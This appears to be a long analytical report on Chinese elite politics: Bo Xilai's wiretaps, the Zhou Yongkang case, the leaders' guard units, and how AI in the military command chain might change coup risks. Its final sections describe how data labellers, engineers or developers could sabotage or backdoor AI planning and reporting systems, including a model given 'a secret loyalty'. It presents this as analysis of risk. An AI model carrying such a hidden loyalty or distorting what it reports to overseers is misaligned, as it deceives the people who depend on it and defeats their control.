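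Some of these claims are better supported than others. Nearly a dozen people with party ties confirmed the wiretapping, but all of them spoke anonymously, and Bo had already fallen from power, so some may have wanted to discredit him. The claim about almost every visiting leader is the weakest, because the analyst heard it from a colonel he had dined with. The sources also do not establish what Bo intended in August 2011. The article says that he ordered the monitoring of Ma's line, but also that Beijing was angry whether or not he had meant to tap Hu. Bo may have been targeting Ma, whose colleagues were investigating Chongqing, and overheard Hu only because Hu was on the other end of the line.

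The Chinese government has never publicly confirmed that Chongqing intercepted Hu's calls, but at Wang's trial in September 2012, prosecutors said he had put many people under technical surveillance without approval or with forged approvals. They did not name these people.

### How Wang turned on Bo

After the discovery, central security officials and discipline inspectors focused on Wang. By early 2012 the inspectors had up to four teams in Chongqing, two of them undercover, according to the same political analyst. They were also looking at a police bribery case in a Liaoning city where Wang had once been police chief. A senior party editor told Ansfield and Johnson that Bo wanted to blame the wiretapping on Wang and that Wang did not dare to say Bo had ordered it.

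A party academic with ties to Bo said that Wang privately sent the discipline commission two complaints, the first anonymous and the second under his own name. Both accused Bo of opposing the central leadership, including by wiretapping its members. The commission declined to investigate. Bo heard about the complaints and thought he could survive them.

In November 2011 Bo's wife, Gu Kailai, poisoned Neil Heywood, a British businessman with whom she had quarrelled over money. Wang's police covered up the murder, but Wang secretly recorded Gu talking about it. In late January 2012 he told Bo that she was a suspect. Bo hit him and, within days, removed him as police chief.

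On 6 February Wang drove to the American consulate in Chengdu and stayed for more than 30 hours. He talked mostly about Heywood and is not thought to have mentioned the wiretaps, which would have incriminated him as well. He left with officials from the Ministry of State Security, who took him to Beijing and out of Bo's reach. Bo, who had found out that Wang had been tapping him and his wife too, then detained Wang's wiretapping specialist, a district police chief from Liaoning.

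The central leadership dismissed Bo from his Chongqing post on 15 March. A preliminary indictment that circulated inside the party that month accused him of damaging its unity by collecting evidence on other leaders. Officials told Ansfield and Johnson that they would keep this accusation out of the public case because it was too damaging, and that the murder and the money were enough. The trial did omit it, and in September 2013 a court sentenced Bo to life in prison for bribery, embezzlement and abuse of power.

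The court sentenced Wang to 15 years. Gulf Times lists nine years for bribery, seven for bending the law, and two each for defection and abuse of power, which the court combined into the shorter term. The court gave him credit for reporting Gu's role in the murder. His surveillance, which had so alarmed the leadership, fell under the abuse-of-power charge and accounted for at most two of the 15 years.

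### Zhou Yongkang and the coup that nobody has found

Zhou Yongkang was the Standing Committee member in charge of domestic security. He had been minister of public security from 2002 to 2007 and then headed the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which oversees the police, state security, prosecutors and courts. He reportedly backed Bo as his successor. Bo may have tapped his phone anyway, since the analyst listed Zhou among the visiting leaders Bo spied on.

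Within days of Bo's dismissal, people wrote online that military vehicles had entered Beijing. Police arrested six people and closed 16 websites, according to BBC News' *China arrests over coup rumours*, and the two largest microblogging services turned off comments for three days. A press report reposted in MCLC List's *clamp down over online rumors* traced the stories to a disagreement among senior leaders over whether to remove Bo. Zhou was rumored to be behind a coup, but most Chinese analysts dismissed the story as a fabrication.

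Very little evidence of the supposed coup attempt has emerged since. Nobody has publicly identified a unit that moved or an officer who received an order. Zhou also kept his title until November, eight months later. The other leaders might have left him there to avoid a scandal before the congress, and some press reports said he had quietly given up daily control of the police. But when the Soviet leaders decided in 1953 that Beria was dangerous, they had him arrested at a meeting rather than leave him in office.

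The party opened an internal investigation of Zhou in 2013, after he had retired. It announced the investigation in July 2014 and expelled him that December. Prosecutors charged him in April 2015 with bribery, abuse of power and disclosing state secrets. China Daily's *Zhou Yongkang sentenced to life in prison* (2015) reports that the court tried him behind closed doors on 22 May, because the case involved state secrets, and sentenced him to life for bribery on 11 June. He pleaded guilty and did not appeal. Chinascope's *Zhou Yongkang Sentenced to Life in Prison* adds that he received seven years for abuse of power and four for disclosing state secrets. He was the first former Standing Committee member to stand trial since the Gang of Four.

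### Conspirators or defeated rivals?

The party made its political accusations separately from the criminal charges. In March 2015 the Supreme People's Court wrote in its annual report that Zhou and Bo had engaged in "non-organizational political activities". A professor at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, had never come across this term, according to Xinhua's *SPC uses novel rhetoric in new corruption allegations* (2015). *China charges former security czar with graft, revealing state secrets* notes that Zhou's indictment two weeks later did not repeat the phrase.

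According to Huang in the South China Morning Post, Xi went further in October 2016, telling party leaders that Bo, Zhou, Ling Jihua, Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong had "all engaged in political conspiracy activities".

| Official | Post | What he could have brought to a plot | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo Xilai | Party secretary of Chongqing | A city's police and their recordings | Life, 2013 |
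| Zhou Yongkang | Head of the political-legal apparatus | National police and state security | Life, 2015 |
| Ling Jihua | Director of the General Office | Leaders' schedules, documents and secure lines | Life, 2016 |
| Xu Caihou | Vice-chairman of the CMC | Officers who owed him promotions | Died in 2015 before trial |
| Guo Boxiong | Vice-chairman of the CMC | The same | Life, 2016 |

The offices these five men held are the best argument that the conspiracy was real. Ling held the job that Wang Dongxing had used in 1976 to help Hua Guofeng arrest the Gang of Four, and the two generals were the most senior officers in the country. If the five had worked together, they would have controlled most of what a palace coup in Beijing needs. In January 2016 the discipline commission claimed that the cases against Zhou and Ling had removed major hidden political threats, according to *CHINA-INTERNAL*,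 a bulletin from the Indian research centre CCAS. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese President Xi Jinping 'Foiled Coup Plot'* reports that Liu Shiyu, the head of the securities regulator, said at the 2017 party congress that Xi had saved the party, the military and the nation by foiling a plot.

The historian Hong Zhenkuai told Radio Free Asia that this language came close to describing a coup, but that the public trial evidence contained no such accusation. The omission is weak evidence against a coup attempt, because the party also kept the tapping of Hu's calls out of Bo's trial, despite fairly good evidence that some tapping took place.

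The dates are a bigger problem for the official story. The five men held these posts together only until March 2012, when Hu was still the leader. Ling lost the General Office that September, and Zhou, Xu and Guo left the party leadership in November, at the congress that brought Xi to power. Any joint plot against Xi after he took office would therefore have depended on men who had already lost the posts that made them dangerous. They could have plotted earlier to stop him taking power, but no official has said when they met, what they planned or which troops they meant to use.

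The list of culprits also changed as more people fell. An earlier speech by Xi, quoted in MCLC List's *Xi book and talk of plots*, named Su Rong, a former provincial party secretary, alongside Zhou, Bo, Xu and Ling, but did not mention Guo. That speech accused them of breaking political discipline, a lesser charge than conspiracy, so the two lists are not strictly comparable. By October 2017 Liu had added Sun Zhengcai, a later party secretary of Chongqing whom Xi had purged that summer. The list would grow in this way if the label mainly meant "senior official who lost", but also if investigators kept finding accomplices.

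In a speech reported in China Daily's *Xi warns of Party 'cabals and cliques'* (2016), Xi denied that the fight against corruption was "a House of Cards power struggle", a reference to the American television series. The same article describes Zhou, Xu and Ling as heads of factions tied together by business interests. Analysts interviewed for Radio Free Asia's *China's President Xi Jinping Hits Out at 'Political Conspiracies' in Keynote Speech* took Xi's conspiracy accusation that October as a sign that the struggle at the top was continuing.

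The party's own definition of political conspiracy may explain much of the disagreement. The CCP Central Committee's *关于新形势下党内政治生活的若干准则* (2016), its norms for political life inside the party, lists pretending to obey, forming cliques and scheming for power and position as examples. An official could do all of this without involving the military. Bo and Zhou probably did, if Zhou was helping Bo get a Standing Committee seat. The official charge could then be true even if nobody planned a coup. On the public evidence, Bo appears to have taken control of a city's police for his faction during a succession struggle. A five-man plot to seize power by force remains unproven.

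### Who controls the police now

Xi and his colleagues reduced the power of Zhou's post when Zhou left it. His successor, Meng Jianzhu, sat on the Politburo but not on its Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party, and no head of the political-legal commission has had a vote there since. In late 2013 the party also created a national security commission, chaired by Xi as general secretary. The security chief still coordinates a huge apparatus, but he now works under that commission.

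Investigators also removed many of the people who ran the police and intelligence services. They detained Ma Jian, a vice-minister of state security, in early 2015. In 2022 Fu Zhenghua, a senior policeman who had reportedly led the inquiry into Zhou, received a suspended death sentence for corruption. In the same week a court gave the same sentence to Sun Lijun, a vice-minister of public security whom the party accused of running his own "political clique". Either a new faction had formed in the police within a few years of Zhou's fall, or Xi was still using that accusation against people he wanted to remove. In October 2022 Chen Wenqing, who had been a deputy head of the discipline commission before running state security, took over Zhou's old post.

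The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that guards buildings and suppresses riots, used to answer to both the CMC and the State Council, China's cabinet. The cabinet exercised its control through the public security ministry, and Zhou had been the force's first political commissar while he was minister. Local officials could also call out its units. Xinhua's *Armed police to be commanded by CPC Central Committee, CMC* (2017) announced that the force would answer to the CMC alone from 1 January 2018. Viola Zhou's *Why China's armed police will now only take orders from Xi* put the force at 1.5 million and cited observers who said the aim was to stop local authorities from using it against the leadership in Beijing.

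The separation is incomplete. Wuthnow (2022) explains in *Who Commands The Gun* that the new rules still let officials down to the prefecture, the tier below the province, take command in some circumstances, so that units can respond quickly to riots and disasters. He found that localities had applied the rules unevenly. A leader who wanted to end this exception would have to accept slower responses.

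The transfer protects Xi from a security minister who commands his own troops, as Beria did. It also puts both the army and the armed police under the Central Military Commission, which makes them less useful as the kind of counterweights De Bruin studied. A faction that captured the commission would now control both forces.

### Bo's dependence on Wang

Wang had built Chongqing's surveillance system, brought in his own specialist and could listen to anyone in the city, including his boss, Bo. Bo apparently had no independent way to check what Wang was recording. When investigators arrived, Bo needed someone to blame and chose Wang, who knew more about him than anyone else did.

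The central leaders learned about the wiretaps from their own equipment, which had detected one months before Wang fled, and not from Wang. The discipline commission turned down his complaints. Wang finally ruined Bo by giving an account of a murder to foreigners whom the party could not silence. An operator with compromising files may therefore be less dangerous to his boss than he seems, unless somebody powerful wants to read them.

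With software that transcribes and searches calls, Bo could have found out what visiting leaders were saying about him without a team of policemen to listen to the recordings. But somebody would still have had to maintain the system, and its logs could have shown that the searches came from Bo's office, which would have made it harder to blame Wang.

Beijing could guard against another Bo by running regional surveillance through a central system and inspecting every search. But the system's administrators would have access to far more than Wang did, possibly including the general secretary's calls.

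## The units that guard the leaders

The bodyguards of China's general secretary can seize him at any time. Bo Xilai's police may have eavesdropped on the general secretary, but they were in no position to seize him. *The authority, functions and political intrigues of the General Office*, a study of the Chinese party's central secretariat, puts the guard regiment at about 8,000 men in 1969, when the army had several million. In 1976, a few dozen members of the regiment were enough to arrest the Gang of Four.

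A guard unit's main advantage is that it can act before others can respond. Its members are already armed and past the gates, so they do not have to cross a city where people would notice them. They control who enters and leaves the building, so they can hold the leader and turn away anyone who might help him. If their commander also controls the switchboard, the leader cannot call a garrison, and the garrison commanders do not know what has happened. By the time they find out, they may be facing a new leadership that has the old leader in custody. Paine (2020), in *The Dictator's Power‐Sharing Dilemma*, calls this advantage of insiders a "quick-strike ability".

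In August 1991, Soviet plotters used their control of the KGB's guard service to isolate Mikhail Gorbachev without firing a shot, although their coup still failed in Moscow. Yuri Plekhanov, who ran the service, used his authority to get their delegation through the gate of Gorbachev's holiday villa in Crimea. Gorbachev tried one telephone after another and found them all dead. Plekhanov then left with the head of Gorbachev's personal bodyguard. The other bodyguards stayed loyal and kept their weapons, but they could not put Gorbachev in touch with anyone who could help.

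### The guardianship dilemma

A guard able to protect a ruler is also able to seize him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma and usually apply it to whole armies. They have traditionally concluded that a ruler should prefer weak or divided forces unless he faces a strong enemy outside the regime, in which case he has to accept capable forces and the risk of a coup.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that this reasoning overlooks a consequence of a coup, which is that soldiers who overthrow a government must then deal with the enemy it was facing. The stronger that enemy is, the less attractive a coup becomes, so a serious threat can make the soldiers more loyal. Similarly, a bodyguard commander who overthrew the leader would have to deal with the rest of his own country's army. He can seize the leader alone but probably cannot govern alone,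 so he has a reason to look for a partner with a claim to rule, as Wang Dongxing did with Hua Guofeng.

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, describes a second kind of disloyalty besides the coup, in which soldiers stand aside while a popular uprising or a rebellion brings the ruler down. In his account, dictators fear competent forces mainly because such forces often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to risk much for the current ruler, even if they would never plot against him. A force that depends on the ruler personally may fight less well, but it has more to lose if he falls.

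Suppose a competent force would defeat an uprising 90% of the time if it fought, but has only a 50% chance of fighting. It would save the ruler 45% of the time, so a personally loyal force that always fights and wins 60% of the time is the better choice. The competent force is better only if the chance that it will fight is above two-thirds. According to Paine, this happens in narrow circumstances, when the outsiders are radicals who threaten everyone in the regime, including the officers.

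Paine's model is about mass movements, but his reasoning applies even more strongly to a palace coup. The plotters belong to the same party as the leader, want to keep the state running and will need bodyguards themselves, so they can truthfully tell the guards that nothing will change for them. In 1964 the KGB chairman replaced the guards at Khrushchev's homes without a fight. A leader who fears his colleagues more than mass movements should therefore want guards whose careers would end with his own.

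A shared past can also make guards trustworthy. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion are durable because their leaders and commanders learned to rely on one another during a long war. Mao had known his guard commander, Wang Dongxing, since before 1949 and said he was used to having him at his side, but Xi cannot have a guard commander with that history.

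### Who commands the guards

In the Soviet Union, the KGB's Ninth Directorate guarded the party leaders for most of the period after Stalin. Russia, which is no longer a single-party state, separated the guards from the secret police after 1991. Its Federal Protective Service answers to the president rather than to the security service that succeeded the KGB, and has since taken over the government's secure communications.

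North Korea's Guard Command protects the Kim family and their residences. Outside estimates put its size in the tens of thousands, but they rely heavily on defectors' accounts. The leader's closest bodyguards belong to a separate office, and other security services guard the capital. A Guard Command commander who wanted to seize Kim would therefore have to get past people who do not take his orders.

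China's equivalent is the Central Guard Bureau, which some sources translate as the Central Security Bureau. It controls the Central Guard Regiment, long known as Unit 8341. In 1953 the regiment had about 1,000 men under the Ministry of Public Security, and its main task was to protect five leaders. During the Cultural Revolution the party expanded it to the size of a division and moved it to the General Office.

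The bureau has several superiors on paper. The General Office and the Ministry of Public Security jointly lead it, and it is also the security bureau of the army's Joint Staff Department, with officers who hold military rank. In practice the chain of command is shorter. The study of the General Office describes a regiment that takes orders from the office's director, who takes his directly from the top leader. ABP Live, an Indian news site, reports in its 2026 profile of the bureau's current director that the bureau is nominally part of the Ministry of Public Security but answers to Xi's office.

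The top leaders personally approve the regiment's commander and usually choose someone they already trust to direct the bureau. Xi presumably now makes both decisions himself.

The bureau also protects every other member of the Politburo. Their bodyguards therefore work for an organization that answers to the leader, and they know where the members go and whom they meet. This greatly helps a leader attempting a takeover, because the people who would detain a Politburo member may already be guarding him. The bureau's director generally also heads the committee that runs the leaders' medical care, so he may know that a leader is dying before most of the Politburo does.

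The Ministry of Public Security's Special Service Bureau is also responsible for protecting senior officials. Dang reports in *China names Zhejiang-born Ling Zhifeng to head the Special Service Bureau* that its new head has the rank of vice-minister. How the two bureaus divide the work is not public.

### Changes of command under Xi

Xi inherited Lieutenant General Cao Qing as head of the bureau. In March 2015 he replaced Cao with Cao's deputy, Wang Shaojun, and no official explained why. The South China Morning Post's *Is Xi Jinping protecting himself from an internal threat?* reported the change, citing three unnamed sources who said that Wang would also command the regiment. Vanessa Cai gave the same account in the newspaper after Wang's death. Cao became a deputy commander of the Beijing military region, so he kept a senior post but lost his daily access to the leaders.

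Wang left in 2021 and died on 26 April 2023 of an illness that the authorities did not name. They announced his death three months later.

For the next five years Beijing did not say who had succeeded him. China-watchers believed it was Zhou Hongxu, a major general born in 1971 who had commanded an artillery regiment and served as deputy chief of staff of the Northern Theater's ground forces. The White House confirmed this in late September 2026, when it published a guest list for a state dinner in Xi's honour that named Zhou as director of the bureau, according to Antena 3's *Misteriosul Zhou Hongxu, „omul forte" al lui Xi Jinping a fost identificat*, which relays a CNN report. Sing Tao Daily (2026) noted that he also attended as a deputy director of the General Office, a post that had not been publicly listed for him before. Sing Tao and the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, in its report on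 the guest list, write the last character of his name differently.

The second title matters for the chain of command. The study of the General Office, written when nothing credible was known about Wang's successor, inferred that Xi had run the bureau directly since 2021. Zhou Hongxu's appointment puts a named officer back in the chain, formally below Cai Qi, the Standing Committee member who directs the General Office. Xi may still deal with Zhou directly, since the title could be mainly a matter of rank.

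Chinascope's *Central Security Bureau's Leadership Change* describes Zhou Hongxu as the first head brought in from outside the bureau. An outsider would have no following among the guards, which should make him more dependent on Xi and less able to lead them against Xi. But ABP Live reports that Zhou appeared behind Xi on a visit to Kathmandu in 2019, so he may have spent years among the bodyguards before he took charge of them.

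Much of the rest is speculation or rumour. Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a party newspaper, made an informed guess when he told CNN that Xi might be showing Zhou Hongxu in public because he plans to promote him. A commentary of 20 September 2026 on Aboluowang, a Chinese-language site hostile to the party, went much further and called Zhou the man most able to threaten Xi and deeply involved in struggles at the top. That is rumour, and no public record shows Zhou taking part in a purge. The commentary also guessed, from his seat at a meeting with India's prime minister, that Zhou had secretly become a deputy director of the General Office. This turned out to be right, but it isn't evidence for the commentary's larger claims.

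### Presidential guards elsewhere

De Bruin found that rival forces, a category that includes presidential guards, make coups more likely to fail, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, an interview about her research. The finding concerns how well these forces stop coups by others, not how likely guards are to stage one themselves. It also groups bodyguards with much larger police forces.

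In two African coups, the presidential guard detained the president, and the army's response decided whether the coup succeeded. In Burkina Faso in September 2015, the guard detained the interim president and prime minister. Army units marched on the capital, and the president was back in office within about a week. In Niger in July 2023, the head of the presidential guard, Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained the president. The army command announced its support the next day, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed, and Tchiani became the country's ruler. Neither country was a single-party state. In China, the guards would also need the party's leading bodies to approve their action.

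### Automating the guard's work

Governments publish very little about the technology that protects their leaders, so researchers have to infer the effects of automation from the tasks that guards perform.

Of the guards' tasks, access control is the easiest to automate. Software can use cameras and passes to check everyone at a gate against a list, open the doors, and assign guards to their posts. Whoever edits the list can admit a team of strangers or keep out a loyal general, and the guards at the gate may see nothing unusual. Surveillance software, by contrast, could expose a plot by the guards' commander if it detects ten guards gathering where only two should be, provided the alert goes to someone other than the commander.

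The leaders' telephones already depend on a few technicians. The General Office's Confidential Bureau runs the encrypted "red phones" through an exchange called Station 39. Its operators live on site, go home once a month and may not tell their families where they work. The rules forbid them to listen to calls. But investigators alleged that Ling Jihua, who directed the General Office until 2012, had tried to tap other officials' secure lines, and they reportedly found 2,700 of the office's confidential documents at his home. An automatic exchange would need fewer operators, but it could let one person search calls that a roomful of people once had to listen to. The party still keeps most secret documents on paper to prevent leaks, which suggests it is wary of this risk.

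Drones can patrol without getting tired, and guards need jammers to stop hostile drones. Some jammers can also cut off mobile phones, so an officer could isolate a building while appearing to defend it. Armed drones would matter more, because their operators could hold off a relief force without persuading a company of guards to fire on fellow soldiers.

Having fewer human guards generally lowers the risk that one of them will assassinate the leader. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her. If one guard in a thousand would kill the leader, a leader with 200 guards near him has an 18% chance of having at least one such guard among them, compared with 2% for a leader with 20.

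A guard commander who leads a coup needs his men to obey him, and each of them might refuse. Suppose he orders the guards on the leader's corridor to detain the leader, and each has a one-in-five chance of refusing. If they decide independently, ten guards will all obey only 11% of the time, but two will both obey 64% of the time. These figures are invented, and real guards would copy one another, but they show how reducing the number of guards removes possible objectors as well as possible traitors. A refusal also helps only if the guard can stop the others or reach someone outside. Gorbachev's loyal bodyguards could do neither, but the guards at Lin Biao's villa got a warning through to Beijing in 1971.

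Automation also brings in engineers who never stand guard but who install the cameras, update the software and hold spare credentials. Some of them probably work for contractors. The party can confine telephone operators to their station for a month at a time, but it would find it harder to confine everyone who writes software for the doors. These people could also betray the leaders, so automation may not much reduce the number of possible traitors.

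The second claim, that whoever administers the system inherits the guard commander's position, is only partly true. The administrator could trap the leader, cut his telephones and delay the alarm, but he would still need armed people to make the arrest, and guards who realized what was happening could break down a door. He would also lack the commander's personal standing with the leader and the guards. Acting alone, he could probably cause a few hours of confusion. If the same system controlled armed drones or robots, he would also have the force to make the arrest.

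Until then he matters because of what he can do for others. A commander who wants to seize the leader would have to recruit or deceive him, and a leader who fears the commander could use him as an independent source of warnings. This protection disappears if one person holds both jobs. The director of China's General Office already oversees both the guards and the secure telephones, and Russia has combined them in one service. If the same organization also ran the gates, cameras and drones, its staff could respond to an attack within seconds. Giving those systems to a separate body would force plotters to recruit in two organizations, but the guards would have to wait for someone else to open a door or restore a line while the leader was in danger.

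## The chairman responsibility system and command of AI-equipped forces

If a Chinese leader's guards turned on him, only troops from outside the compound could rescue him. His captors would need those troops to stay in barracks or change sides. The leader and his captors would both want to give orders in the name of the chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), and the chairman responsibility system sets out what such orders can cover and how they reach the troops. In *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, written after the fall of Zhang Youxia in January 2026, Holly Snape pieces the system together from party and military documents. Many are secret, so she often relies on Chinese articles and press briefings that describe them.

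### One chairman for party and army

The party's leader has not always commanded its army. Deng Xiaoping chaired the Central Military Commission in the 1980s while other men served as general secretary. In 1987 the party dropped the requirement that the commission's chairman sit on the Politburo Standing Committee. Jiang Zemin kept the chairmanship from 2002 to 2004, when Hu Jintao was general secretary and Jiang was no longer on the Central Committee. Different men held the two posts for about a third of the time between 1981 and 2012, when Xi Jinping took over. While the posts were split, a general could resist one party leader in the name of another. Under Xi's doctrine, only the general secretary can represent the party's will to the army.

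China's state constitution has put the chairman of the state CMC in charge of that body since 1982, but the party constitution used to have no similar provision for the party CMC. When the leadership changes, the party chooses its commission in the autumn, and the legislature appoints the state commission four to six months later. In the winter of 2012–13, Xi chaired the party commission while Hu still chaired the state one. If they had disagreed in a crisis, a commander could have cited the state constitution as grounds for obeying Hu. In 2017 the party wrote the chairman responsibility system into its own constitution. The two commissions can still have different chairmen for several months, but the party's chairman can now cite the party constitution to support his authority.

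The commission's internal work rules are not public, so Snape takes their content from a 2018 article in a Chinese leadership journal. Under the rules, troop operations, the appointment and removal of senior officers, major spending and the development of major weapons all need the chairman's approval. He must also review and sign every document issued in the commission's name. The vice-chairmen only assist him. They cannot hold an executive or enlarged meeting of the commission unless he has approved the meeting and its agenda. They also need his permission to leave Beijing to inspect troops, so a vice-chairman who wanted to sound out commanders in the provinces would have to ask him to approve the trip.

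Xi can also accuse generals of violating the system. The military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, charged Zhang Youxia with trampling on it. In 2016, the paper had accused two earlier vice-chairmen, Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, of undermining it, according to IDSA's *Xi Jinping, the Chinese Military and the Struggle for Power*. Vice-chairmen had wide authority under Hu, but Snape notes that the party applies its rules to past conduct even if people considered it legitimate at the time. A general therefore cannot be sure that following today's practice will protect him later.

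### How reports go up and orders come down

One man can decide everything only if others tell him what needs deciding and check that his decisions are carried out. A 2014 document introduced three mechanisms for this.

- **Requesting instructions and reporting back.** A party organization inside a military unit must ask a designated higher one for instructions on important matters, then report on what it did.
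- **Supervised inspection.** Superiors check whether units have complied and make them correct what they got wrong. In 2018 the CMC sent out six inspection teams to examine how fully units were following the chairman responsibility system.
- **Information services.** Staff widen the channels through which reports arrive, verify the reports and select the ones that are useful to the chairman.

All three depend on the chairman's attention. In *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, Phillip Saunders calls high-level attention the scarcest resource in government and argues that Xi had to rely on generals he trusted because he could not do everything himself. Snape adds that too many requests for instructions can cause a logjam. If 200 reports a day reached the chairman's office and he could read 20, the staff who chose the 20 would strongly influence what he knew.

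The reports may also be untrue. In March 2024 He Weidong, then a CMC vice-chairman, complained that the commission's leaders were receiving false reports, according to the US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). The mechanisms had existed for about ten years by then. Saunders thinks the people meant to watch the army for Xi eventually became corrupt themselves, probably including Zhong Shaojun, a longtime aide whom Xi had placed in the CMC's General Office.

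Xi has had more success in shortening the chain of command. Until 2016 four general departments stood between the chairman and the troops, and their heads sat on the CMC. Xi abolished the departments and replaced seven military regions with five theatre commands, each responsible for operations in its part of the country. He also became commander-in-chief of the joint operations command centre, which directs operations involving several services. Observers at the time thought the title was largely symbolic. The centre was then part of the Joint Staff Department, but by 2022 it seems to have reported only to the CMC. If so, Xi can send an order to a theatre command without going through the chief of the joint staff, who might have delayed it.

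In April 2024 Xi reorganized the military's networks in a similar way. He dissolved the Strategic Support Force and put its space and cyber branches directly under the CMC, along with a new Information Support Force. The new force runs the military's information networks and provides communications for all the services. An order from Xi can now bypass several generals who might once have blocked it, but it probably still has to travel over this force's network.

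### Doctrine, requests and systems in use

China's military doctrine gives AI a large role in command. The military's core operational concept, multi-domain precision warfare, calls for a network of sensors and command systems that would let a central command combine forces from every service and strike an enemy's weak points. AI would process the data quickly enough for commanders to act on it. The military developed this concept for a war with the United States, but the centre could also use such a network to direct distant units against a domestic political rival.

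Procurement documents show what the military has tried to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, or to help commanders plan a response to major events at home and abroad. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (Emerging Technology Observatory) describes a request for a system that would use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

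Most of these projects were probably prototypes. Budgets were generally small, suppliers often had only three to six months, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. They could not tell whether the projects produced anything that worked. The documents have since disappeared from the internet, so it is hard for others to check the researchers' quotations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, where they work, says it has also studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in the same two years. The military was therefore signing contracts as well as inviting bids, but a signed contract does not show that troops used the product.

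There is less evidence of systems in regular use. The Department of War reports that China is fielding satellites that detect and track objects automatically. A rocket force drone unit also supplied reconnaissance during an exercise around Taiwan in October 2024. Chinese officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model an enemy's behaviour, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. None of this shows that software passes orders to Chinese troops, or that China has fielded a weapon that chooses its own targets. Probasco and colleagues left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study, so their report is a poor guide to autonomous weapons.

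The same procurement study suggests that Chinese leaders want AI advice partly because they doubt their officers' judgement. This is a concern about competence, and China's officers have not fought a war for decades. But software that reduces the need for officers' judgement also makes it easier for leaders to do without officers who object.

Official Chinese texts nevertheless describe AI as an aid to human decisions. The government's 2017 AI plan calls for AI to provide "strong support to command and decision-making". The US Department of War describes a planning process in which staff simulate several courses of action and commanders adjust their plans based on the results. Beijing has also affirmed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

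To keep AI under party control, the right human has to be in charge of it, not just any human. The chairman responsibility system addresses this by reserving major operations for the chairman and making named people at each level accountable for enforcing his authority. As Snape describes them, its rules cover officers and documents but not software. If an AI planner chose the unit, the route and the target, the chairman could satisfy the rules by signing the plan.

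Nuclear warning is an extreme example of how little a human approval might involve. China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three or four minutes. Ground radars can then check the alert. The military is working towards the ability to fire back before the incoming warheads land. Whoever decided whether to fire back would have only minutes and would depend almost entirely on the warning system's data.

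### One order, from chairman to brigade

Suppose plotters have seized the state television headquarters. The chairman is still free and orders a brigade outside Beijing to retake the building. The military does not publish the exact route such an order would take, so the table below is a reconstruction. Its last column describes a hypothetical chain in which AI sorts the reports, drafts the order and sends it to crewless vehicles.

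| Link | Who could delay, alter or refuse today | New hands in an AI-run chain |
|---|---|---|
| A report reaches the chairman | Duty officers and the CMC's General Office, who can hold it back or reword it | People who label the training data or set the filters that rank reports |
| The chairman approves an operation | The chairman, and aides who control access to him | Officials who issue and cancel his credentials |
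| The joint operations command centre drafts the order | Staff officers, who can question it or change its terms | Engineers who update the planning model |
| The network carries it | Signals officers of the Information Support Force, who can delay or cut it off | Administrators who hold the encryption keys and can edit the logs |
| The theatre command passes it on | The commander and political commissar, who can ask for confirmation | Whoever decides when the software may bypass this level |
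| The brigade moves | Its commander, commissar and battalion officers, who can say they are not ready | Contractors and technicians who can disable vehicles remotely |
| Troops enter the building | Soldiers, who can refuse to fire | Remote operators, and the people who write the rules for using force |

Today an order issued in the chairman's name would probably face the greatest risk of obstruction at the theatre command and the brigade, where officers can delay it without openly refusing. A commander who wants to see who is winning can ask for written confirmation, report a fuel shortage or wait for his commissar to arrive. Such delays can also help the chairman, because a commander who stops to question a strange order may discover that it is false.

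With AI in the chain, the order could reach the vehicles within seconds, and the chairman could see on a screen which of them had moved. Far fewer officers would have a chance to stall. But the people in the last column could do much of their damage before the crisis began. Someone labelling data could teach the system to treat one unit's movements as routine training, so that no alert reached the chairman when that unit moved on the television headquarters. An engineer could make the planning model list the nearest loyal brigade as unavailable, and the chairman would then choose from the remaining options without knowing that anyone had removed the best one. One of the model's developers might also have built a secret loyalty into it.

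During the crisis, whoever filtered the chairman's information could make it appear to him that a brigade was on the road when it was still in barracks. He could telephone its commander to check, unless the telephones ran through the same network. The credentials office could lock him out entirely, because it would need the power to cancel and replace a chairman's credentials if he lost them, fell ill or died.

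Sabotage of this kind is harder to recognize than disobedience. When a general refuses an order, the chairman knows whom to dismiss and can call another general, but a vehicle that doesn't start may just have broken down. Sabotage in advance is also difficult, because the saboteur has to guess which units and which situation will matter, and his changes have to survive testing. Most of the people in the last column could spoil an order but not forge one, since sending a false order that the troops would accept requires the chairman's credentials or the keys that protect them.

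### Fewer plotters, or one place to capture

The system arguably makes a coup harder by removing people who could organize against the chairman. Heads of the old general departments had their own staffs and a place in the chain of command, and they did not always respond to orders from the centre. Xi abolished their departments, put the vice-chairmen's meetings and travel under his own control, and gave himself a more direct line to the theatres. AI could take this further by replacing many of the staff officers who turn a decision into detailed orders. It could also make the three mechanisms work better. For example, software could catch some of the false reports that the CMC has complained about by comparing a brigade's claim to be ready with its fuel use and satellite images of its vehicles.

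The case against replacing officers with AI is that an officer who can block the chairman's order can also block an order from someone impersonating him. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an order must pass through five officers, each of whom carries out a genuine order 95% of the time and a forged one half the time. Genuine orders then reach the troops 77% of the time and forged ones 3% of the time. If AI replaces three of the officers and passes on any order with valid credentials, and the forger has those credentials, the figures rise to 90% and 25%. In this example, the change helps the forger more than the chairman.

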